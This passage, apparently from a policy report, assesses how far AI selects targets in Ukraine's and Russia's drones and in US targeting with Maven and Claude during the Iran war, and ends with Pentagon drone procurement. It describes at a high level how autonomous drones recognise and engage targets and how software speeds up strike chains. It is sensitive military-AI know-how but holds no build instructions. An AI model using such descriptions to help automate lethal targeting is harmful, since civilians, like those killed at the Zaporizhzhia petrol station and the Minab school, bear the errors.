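Operators can also delegate target selection to different degrees. An operator who sends a drone to a petrol station and lets it pick a fuel tank has delegated much less than one who sends it to search 20 kilometres of road. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, so the petrol station drone is a borderline case.

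### The Lancet and the Molniya

Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition gained automatic lock-on in the second half of 2023. Besides the January 2024 video in which one swerved into debris, the Institute for the Study of War found footage of Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but none of Lancets attacking camouflaged targets. By February 2024, Western experts were questioning how automated the weapon was.

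*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study based on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, gives the fullest account of the Lancet's later development. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, and people at a ground station choose it and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones to spot wildfires and faults in energy infrastructure. So a person selects the target, and the software helps to find and hit it.

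Sometimes it is unclear even whether software steered a weapon in its final approach. ZALA Aero said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering than software control.

The Molniya is a much cheaper Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Early versions reportedly cost about $300. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, compared with about 400 Lancets. Once an operator has locked on to a target, the Molniya's standard terminal guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background. The drone can therefore attack a target without recognising whether it is a tank or a tractor.

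### The V2U

In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert saw six Russian drones flying together. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly found, classified and selected targets themselves and could strike without an operator's approval.

The institute did not name the drone, but it was almost certainly the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence described the following month. Bondar's description of the V2U matches the institute's on the 3-kilogram warhead, the Nvidia Jetson computer, the laser rangefinder, the wing markings and a petrol-engined version that can fly more than 100 kilometres. The two accounts differ only on the range of the ordinary version.

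At that point, the evidence that Russia's V2U drone chose its own targets was weak. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U could search for and select targets alone, but also that it carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly it like an FPV drone. So a program or a person could have chosen the target in any given strike. Calibre Defence judged in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* that such a drone could well recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. But both armies often travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

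In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", meaning the V2U. Her best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other link to an operator, so nobody could steer them. But they might have flown to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so the claim that the V2U selects its own targets depends on its software and on how the drones behave.

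The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition model. Bondar writes that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds, for example as a "car" or "person". Knowing which labels the Russian version uses, and what the drone does after finding a match, would settle whether it chooses its own targets.

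Behavioural evidence is more dramatic but less reliable. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Witnesses could have seen the circling, but they are unlikely to have known the planned route. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered that June and July still had modems, so operators may have been involved.

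Bondar also describes groups of six or seven drones flying at staggered heights. If air defences shoot one down, the others scatter and regroup. She infers that they recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings, but says she can't confirm this. If she is right, Russia has found a way around the problem Joshi described, that the enemy can jam drones that coordinate by radio. But the colours might have been there to help Russian engineers tell the drones apart during tests.

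Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the opposite conclusion around the same time, after more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was "still missing". But a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said in the same article that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it.

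Some of this disagreement is probably about how well the weapons work. Another National Guard programmer said that weapons that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI missed many Russian tanks that people could see. Bondar claims that Russia has sent such a weapon into combat, which it could have done even if the weapon often chose targets badly.

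### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya provided stronger evidence. On 3 July 2026, Serhiy Beskrestnov, the electronic warfare expert who had first documented Russia's fibre-optic drones, warned that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, he wrote that the drone "had only a camera and a computer". Until then, that combination had appeared only on the V2U.

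Three days later, Molniyas attacked a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. The *New York Times* investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. About six drones flew together, and they had no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Some failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The Nvidia computer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts found pictures of the terrain on it and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

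The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so neither the operators nor the software had necessarily targeted the three people it killed.

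"Fully autonomous", in the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), fits the flight and the final choice of target, but people had chosen the petrol station. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) wrote that the July strike might be the first case of Russia using a drone that could target and detonate entirely on the decisions of onboard AI. Bondar had already made a similar claim about the V2U in April. She described the July strike more narrowly, as the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

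This is better evidence than anything about the V2U in 2025, because intact drones, radio silence and readable code all support the same conclusion. It still comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the photographs could not have shown what the software did.

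Dubow adds that Russia got this far while lagging in frontier models. A free image-recognition model and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars were apparently enough, so a country's autonomous weapons are weak evidence of its progress towards AGI.

### Ukraine's robots, carrier drones and swarms

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the robots and drones remotely, although the brigade's announcement made it sound like a battle fought by machines. The attack showed that an army can keep its soldiers out of an assault without giving any of the four functions to software.

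In May 2025, a Ukrainian start-up reported that its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two FPV attack drones, had flown its first autonomous missions in a trial against Russian targets. Three days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced a carrier drone that could find, identify and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away, including aircraft and air defences. It navigates by camera and motion sensors, and can return for another mission if it flies no further than 100 kilometres. If Fedorov's description is accurate, the system performs all four functions. But both he and the company had reasons to promote it, and the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous Ukrainian and Russian carrier drones were.

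AI made no decisions about targets in Operation Spiderweb, the most famous Ukrainian drone attack of that period, according to Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas, a Ukrainian organisation that develops military technology. She told Euromaidan Press that AI mainly kept the drones stable and supported their operators in the June 2025 attack.

By mid-2025 Ukrainian forces had also flown more than 100 missions with software from a company called Swarmer. The software lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first and adapt if one fails. Drones can coordinate in this way using a list of targets that a person has drawn up. The number of missions does not show how large the groups were or how often the software changed the plan.

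Russian industry has made similar promises but has delivered less. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented a combat aircraft that would manage a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

In July 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. Nobody had reported any deaths from attacks in those tests by late August. Fedorov was in a position to know, and his statement is unusually direct, but it describes tests, and he had promoted AI weapons for years.

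### Ten thousand Hornets

The largest recent figure is for the Hornet, made by Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy. On 2 September 2026, a defence source confirmed to Janes, a defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia over the previous three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, and as many in three months as all the AI-enhanced drones Ukraine is known to have begun buying in 2024.

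Janes' reference book credits the Hornet with an optical system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". This covers recognising and engaging targets, but leaves open whether the drone selects them. The description fits both a drone whose operator confirms each target over a link and one that attacks the first truck it recognises, which are very different ways of waging war.

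Russian statements do not settle whether these weapons choose their own targets either. A security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones flying into Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. This describes how the drones navigate and leaves open how they select targets. In October a Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, dismissed the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth and said that it uses preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Kuzyakin has an interest in belittling an enemy weapon. Even if his description is correct, it would not make the Hornet less autonomous, because any trained network that no longer learns in flight is preset in this sense and can still choose a target.

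### Why video and wreckage prove so little

Strike video usually reaches the public because the drone transmitted it, and a drone that can transmit may also have been receiving an operator's commands. The most autonomous weapons have no link, so they transmit no video. Footage of the last few seconds looks much the same whether a person or a program picked the target. A box drawn around a tank on the screen shows that recognition software was running, but not that it chose the target.

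Wreckage can be more useful, but people often conclude too much from the computer found in it. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* reports that in 2025 a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called Russia's MS001 drone a "digital predator" that selects the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands, and linked this to its Nvidia Jetson Orin. The same module could just as well compare camera images with a map. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile, but that alone does not show that the missile chooses what to hit.

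A missing antenna shows that nobody steered the drone, but only if the wreck is intact enough to establish that it never had one. Recovered code can show which objects a drone could recognise. To prove that a drone selects its own targets, an independent laboratory would have to run the software from an intact one on pictures of several possible targets and see whether it picks one without a command. A flight log would show whether the drone had done this in combat.

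| System | Functions it reportedly performs without a person | Who makes the claim | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Engaging, after lock-on | Its maker and an operator | Control logs showing when the operator let go |
| Standard Molniya | Engaging | Bondar, from Russian reports | A test of the tracking software with the radio off |
| V2U, late 2025 | All four | Ukrainian specialists and Bondar | Independent tests of software from an intact drone |
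| Autonomous Molniya, 2026 | Navigating and engaging, plus recognising and selecting at a place people chose | Ukrainian officials and experts | The same tests, and data from the drone that killed the three civilians |
| GOGOL-M | All four | Its maker and Fedorov | Mission logs, including any request for approval |
| Swarmer's software | Deciding the order of strikes | Ukrainian reports | A record of who entered the targets |
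| Hornet | Recognising and engaging, often navigating; selecting is unclear | Janes and an unnamed defence source | The rules and software settings for approving a strike |

Ukraine could supply the missing evidence about its own weapons, but that would also show Russia how to fool them. It has more reason to publicise what it finds in Russian weapons, partly because each Western chip in a wreck supports its case for tighter export controls. Those findings may still be correct, but because Ukraine publishes selectively, the public knows more about the autonomy of Russian drones than of Ukrainian ones and could easily misjudge which side is ahead.

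### 2024, 2025 and late 2026

In 2024, people chose the targets. Software on some drones could follow a target until impact, but it often did so badly. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale that March, but that interest had collapsed by June because another company sold cheap kits that came without training and did not work. An official who called battlefield AI narrow and immature that year was right.

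In 2025 Russia probably began testing a drone, the V2U, that could choose its own targets. The claim was plausible in May, when V2Us still had modems, and much stronger by November, when the drones no longer had them. Ukraine had working software for coordinating drones and at least one carrier drone that its makers called autonomous, but no public evidence showed that either selected targets in regular use.

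As of late 2026, Russia very likely uses drones that make the final choice of target, at least within an area that people have assigned. Ukraine is testing such drones. It is less clear how common they have become. Beskrestnov described mass use in one city, while Meduza reported in August that machine vision had so far been used on a large scale only to lock on to targets that operators had chosen. The biggest unknown is whether the Hornet picks its own targets on most of its flights. If it does, weapons that choose whom to attack are already an ordinary part of the war, but if an operator confirms each target, such weapons are still fairly rare and mostly Russian.

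## AI in targeting and command, and where language models entered war

Headquarters are a more promising place than autonomous weapons to look for combat evidence about general-purpose models. Even weapons that choose their own targets can be narrow systems, whereas headquarters staff read reports, compare sources, weigh options and write orders, which is much closer to the work that language models do in civilian offices.

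### From a drone's video to a strike

Ukraine's main decision-support system is Delta, a shared digital map that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or computer. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a *New York Times* article from August 2026, traces it to volunteers who experimented with reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine in 2014. They passed targets to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the targets were often gone before anyone could fire. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Ukraine developed Delta alongside foreign companies' tools partly because it wanted control of its own system. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

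In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission assisting Ukraine, describes how a target moves through the system. Reconnaissance drones send live video to Vezha, a streaming tool, where an operator might choose 30 feeds that matter to the current fight. The defence ministry's Avengers recognition software examines connected feeds in the background and alerts the operator when it detects a probable vehicle. The operator looks at the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps "howitzer" or "unknown", then publishes it to Delta with its coordinates, the time, the image and the name of the person who reported it.

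Everyone with permission now sees the same object. Analysts can refine the label while a reconnaissance crew keeps watching. Nearby strike crews check whether they have the range, payload and time to attack. The area's commander can usually order the strike without asking a higher headquarters. A pilot then flies the drone to the target, sometimes with terminal guidance for the last stretch. But Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to finish the attack by hand because they destroy more targets that way.

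In this account, AI detects objects near the start of the chain and may steer the drone at the end, while people do the labelling, matching and deciding. Much of the speed comes from the shared record, since nobody has to retype coordinates or wait for a screenshot to pass through several headquarters. In an exercise in Germany, a Ukrainian platoon-sized group using Delta stopped an American armoured brigade, and Andreasen calls the lesson organisational. He is an advocate as well as a witness, because he wants the US Army to license Delta. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use the system, but without access to Ukraine's combat data.

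### What Avengers contributes

Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers detects 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, in about 2.2 seconds each. This figure measures recall. Without a figure for precision, it is impossible to tell how many false detections, such as bushes or tractors, operators have to reject for each real target.

It is also unclear how much of Delta's video the automated detection system examines. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), reports more than 75,000 video streams a day in Delta, or about 2.25 million a month. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites a ministry figure of just over 100,000 streams a month for the detection system. If the ministry counted streams the same way both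 times, the system examined less than 5 per cent of Delta's streams.

Strike totals don't measure how much Avengers helps. Troops logged 200,218 drone strikes in Delta in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January. These include hits on soldiers, shelters and other drones, while Avengers mainly detects vehicles and equipment. The ministry does not say how many of the strikes began with an Avengers alert. Its earlier release, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gave a count of detections for 2024, but the same tank can appear in several crews' videos and may be counted more than once.

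### What Palantir supplied

Palantir began working with Ukraine in June 2022, when its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv. Much of the early work was free, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (2026). By early 2024, according to The Insider, *Time* was reporting that Ukraine's military used Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Gotham, one of the company's best-known products, gathers satellite images, radar data, bank transactions and social media posts, and finds links between people, objects and events.

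After Karp returned to Kyiv in May 2026, Fedorov listed what the two sides had built, including detailed analysis of Russian air attacks, AI that processes large volumes of intelligence, and help in planning strikes deep inside Russia, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) relays a CNN report from a few weeks later on one such tool, PRISMA. According to that report, a military intelligence unit uses PRISMA to plan long-range drone attacks, and the tool can process more than 1,000 targets at once.

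Palantir has therefore mattered most in intelligence and long-range planning, while Delta gives front-line crews a shared view of the battlefield. Fedorov does not mention language models in his list. Palantir, founded in 2003, made combining data from many sources its business long before ChatGPT.

### Russia's search for its own Delta

Russia has wanted such a system for much longer. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar describes an effort dating from the early 2000s to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one automated network. The defence ministry wrote detailed standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux. A version for front-line units reportedly appeared at an exercise in 2016 and entered production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. Bondar blames institutions more than technology.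 The state institutes responsible were good at missiles but still collected software requirements largely on paper questionnaires.

In the meantime, Russian units improvised with civilian apps. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service built for gamers, and many soldiers kept using it after Russia banned it in 2024. They also marked targets in AlpineQuest, a hiking app, until a version containing spyware began circulating in early 2025 and exposed some users' locations.

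The most successful replacement is a pair of programs called Glaz and Groza. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a crew member's tablet, where Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. Bondar writes that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The calculation is ordinary ballistics, so an army can speed up its targeting this much without machine learning.

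Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in managing drones this way. That August, Russia's defence minister announced Svod, a new system for front-line units, with field trials due in the autumn. Ukrainian soldiers have told CSIS about Astra-M, a Russian program that looks like Delta, but its future is uncertain.

There is very little evidence of Russian military use of language models. Russian specialists rate their military image and sound recognition at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, but their language software at only 1 to 3. The military has good reason to want such software, since commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time preparing documents. Bondar writes in her summary that Russian developers already adapt open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download), including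 Qwen and LLaMA, for military use. But her evidence on language models comes mostly from civilian job advertisements, and she found no certified military tool for analysing text in operation.

### Language models in Ukrainian headquarters

Ukraine's armed forces already use general-purpose models, mainly for paperwork. Andreasen writes that soldiers use them to translate, summarise long documents, draft reports and write software. The war therefore offers some evidence about general-purpose AI as well as narrow AI. But nobody has measured how much a faster report helps a brigade, and strike videos don't show it.

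Ukraine has begun to give language models more responsibility, though mostly in plans and trials. In May 2026 Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, called for AI agents in command systems. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. TechRadar took his remarks to mean that Ukraine had begun integrating agents. Ukrinform's *Integration of modern military command and control systems and AI agents urgent* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that projects were under way, but that people at command posts from battalion level upwards were still assessing the forces on both sides and planning operations themselves.

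The clearest example is Marichka, which the armed forces' Central Research Institute presented in July. hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026) describes it as modelled on ChatGPT but closed to outsiders. It is meant to calculate the balance of forces and give a commander several modelled options within minutes. A brigade headquarters now needs 6 to 12 hours to reach such a decision and, according to TechRadar, produces about 20 documents in the process. When presented, Marichka was still a prototype running on training data, without classified information, so its speed was a design goal.

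Other projects are closer to the front but may not use language models. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes an AI model that the alliance developed to analyse Russian activity. Cross (2026), in *Battlefield Intelligence Analysis Drives Ukraine's SPECTR*, reports that field tests began in September on a platform that forecasts Russian movements from past strikes and troop positions. Such forecasting can rely entirely on older statistical methods. The single network that Tsvok expects was still a goal when he spoke to Hunder in June.

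### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States went further in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, when American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Computer vision draws a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone images. A user can select a target and compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A recommendation algorithm ranks these options. The user can then order the attack and watch the result. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

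On 8 April the White House said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites and 1,500 air defence targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to identify these targets and coordinate the attacks.

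The total averages about 340 targets a day. Ukraine logged almost 20 times as many drone strikes a day in June, but a Ukrainian strike may be one cheap drone hitting one soldier, while an American target may be a factory. Counting targets is therefore a poor way to compare the AI behind them. Even the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran are hard to interpret, because planners build databases of possible targets before a war and probably did some of that work months earlier.

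Stanley's claims about time are not entirely clear either. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, he said Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps. The distinction matters because a computer can match a missile to a building in seconds, but legal review of the strike can take longer.

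### What Claude did and what older software did

Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where no other frontier company had yet deployed a model. Before the Iran war, the US military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Decoder called Iran the first war in which the US military used generative AI at scale to select targets and plan strikes.

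Press accounts of what Claude did vary widely. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, cites three people familiar with Maven who said that it provided real-time targeting and ranked targets. But they were describing the whole platform, and Claude was only part of it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a more modest role for Claude, putting intelligence reports into plain language. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details of Claude's use are not public.

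Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, whose tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. Citing Joshi of *The Economist*, the article adds that Claude was a sophisticated interface between the operator and the other models and modules, and that it helped to coordinate them but did not recommend targets directly.

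CSIS suggests a somewhat larger role for language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, said they can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns in them over time. He also said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. These tasks go beyond what an interface does and what a narrow recognition model could do. But Batir left government in 2025, so he was describing what such models can do in Maven rather than what Claude did in Iran.

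The only public estimate of the gain comes from an anonymous official at the same agency, who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. At those rates, computer vision would cut a 100-minute task to 10 minutes, saving 90, and a language model would then cut it to 2, saving another 8. Those 8 minutes could still matter a lot against a missile launcher that is about to move.

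Some of Maven's most impressive results also came before it used Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. For most of that time, Palantir had not yet announced its plan to put Claude on classified networks. An exercise is easier than a war, but the timing suggests that most of the labour saving came from computer vision, combined data and better-organised work.

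The worst known failure of the campaign came from old data. A Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people, by Defense One's count. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently never updated its records. Defense One concludes that Maven let staff generate targets faster than they could check them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to human error in maintaining the intelligence, though it says AI tools almost certainly handled the target at some stage. Neither reports that Claude chose the school. A general-purpose model that could reason across all of Maven's sources, rather than just search them faster, might have detected that the records and recent images disagreed.

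### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As the war began, the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, which supplied Claude. CSIS reports that during a contract renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label from the government. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed early results.

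Central Command used Claude in its strike on Tehran hours after the ban, according to the Soufan Center. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that sources told Bloomberg Claude was central to Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that fitting another company's model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Claude's use after the ban therefore doesn't show that commanders could not fight without it, since even mediocre software can be hard to replace.

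The Pentagon's next actions are better evidence. It reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to provide their technology on classified networks, and Michael promised never to depend on a single model again. Officials evidently wanted frontier models on those networks, and were willing to give up the one they already had to avoid a supplier's restrictions. They seem to have valued Maven itself more than any model in it. On 9 March, five days after the designation (by Vision of Humanity's date), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately budgeted programme.

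### What Iran added to the evidence from Ukraine

During the large air campaign in Iran, officials saw a frontier laboratory's model working inside a targeting system, which they had not seen in Ukraine. Combat has therefore now tested more than narrow AI. The campaign is good evidence that armed forces can use such models under wartime pressure and want to keep doing so, which supports adopting general-purpose models as tools. It is weak evidence of how much the models help. It also doesn't refute Horowitz's remark that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch precision weapons, since armed forces could have carried out much of the campaign with computer vision and data fusion.

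Conditions were also easier than at the Ukrainian front, since American headquarters were mostly far from the fighting and had working networks and plenty of computing power. But Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An enemy with more missiles could make a command system that relies on distant computers much less dependable.

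As it carries out the order to replace Claude, Central Command could make the missing measurement by timing the same staff on the same targeting tasks with Claude, with a rival's model and with no language model, and counting their mistakes. If the staff were only slightly slower without a language model, Defense One's description of an add-on would be about right.

In his testimony, Stanley attributed the 13,000 targets to Maven and its data platform, and did not credit language models for the strikes. His lesson from Ukraine was about drones that cost less than $1,000 and engineers who fix battlefield problems quickly. Elsewhere in his statement, he described frontier models as an office platform with 1.2 million users. But he had a good reason not to praise the language model in Maven, because it came from a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted two months earlier.

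## What the war changed in what armed forces buy

Stanley's lesson from Ukraine was mostly about price, and an army could follow it without buying any AI. Judging whether the war moved officials towards narrow autonomy therefore requires knowing how much of the flying and aiming the new drones do for themselves, as well as how many there are.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the first big American programme, Replicator, in August 2023, eighteen months into the war. Her main reason was China. She said Replicator would help to overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. She also cited Ukraine as an example of what commercial technology could do in a war. Hicks promised several thousand "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, at a cost of about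 $500 million a year.

The programme was meant to produce cheap drones in large numbers, but Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, American loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. For $1 billion, a military could buy 10,000 Switchblades or at least a million Ukrainian drones. The Switchblade had also struggled in Ukraine because its early testing had not prepared it for such heavy jamming.

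Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had not asked for a separate budget line because she thought going without one would be faster, so the money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the aircraft. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the airframe and the other for the munition. Officials still wanted autonomy, but they were bad at buying it.

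### Drone Dominance and the winner on a cable

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Ukraine a much more central place in his July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. He called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and said they had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. He also warned that "adversaries", a term that covers Russia as well as China, make millions of cheap drones a year. The memorandum gave priority to units in the Indo-Pacific.

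The resulting programme, Drone Dominance, set out to buy about 340,000 small drones in four rounds over two years for roughly $1 billion, or about $3,000 each. The first round was planned as 30,000 drones at $5,000 each and the last as 150,000 at $2,300. Steckler puts Ukraine's use at about 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, the first round would last a little over three days and the whole purchase less than six weeks.

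The Shrike 10 Fiber, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall with a British partner, won the opening competition in the American programme most influenced by Ukraine. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, on tests that included ease of use and speed of production. The Shrike is a piloted drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so it needs no AI to get past jamming.

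American manufacturers struggle to match this. One told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because the Pentagon restricts Chinese parts. That is probably an exaggeration, since the first-round price was only about five times that of a typical Ukrainian drone. But a Ukrainian electronics firm told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns, and even Ukraine still depends on Chinese components.

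The Pentagon's fastest recent success also came from copying a simple design. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed to make an attack drone called LUCAS. The firm won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler attributes the success to low cost and a small, specialised firm, and does not credit any advance in AI.

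### From an office to a command

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 sought more than $50 billion for the group, up from about $225 million the year before, though most of the money depended on a separate budget bill. The sum was more than 3 per cent of a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, compared with the 0.05 per cent that Horowitz had struggled to redirect. Congress may not approve the full amount, and deliveries may fall far short of plans, as Replicator's did, but the size of the request shows that the Pentagon takes autonomous warfare seriously.

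The group also focuses more clearly on autonomy than Drone Dominance does. Stanley's office supports it by using AI to find enemy equipment in training and combat footage and to coordinate large swarms. In his testimony, he justified this work with the model of cheap mass "demonstrated in Ukraine" and listed deterring China among the aims of the strategy behind it.

On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon put all its unmanned and autonomous systems under one manager, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that "adversaries collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year" (*Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Seapower Magazine, 2026), repeating the argument of the 2025 memorandum almost word for word. The change took authority away from the services (Scanlon, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office,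 pulling authority from the military services*, 2026), which at least addresses one of the causes of Replicator's failure.

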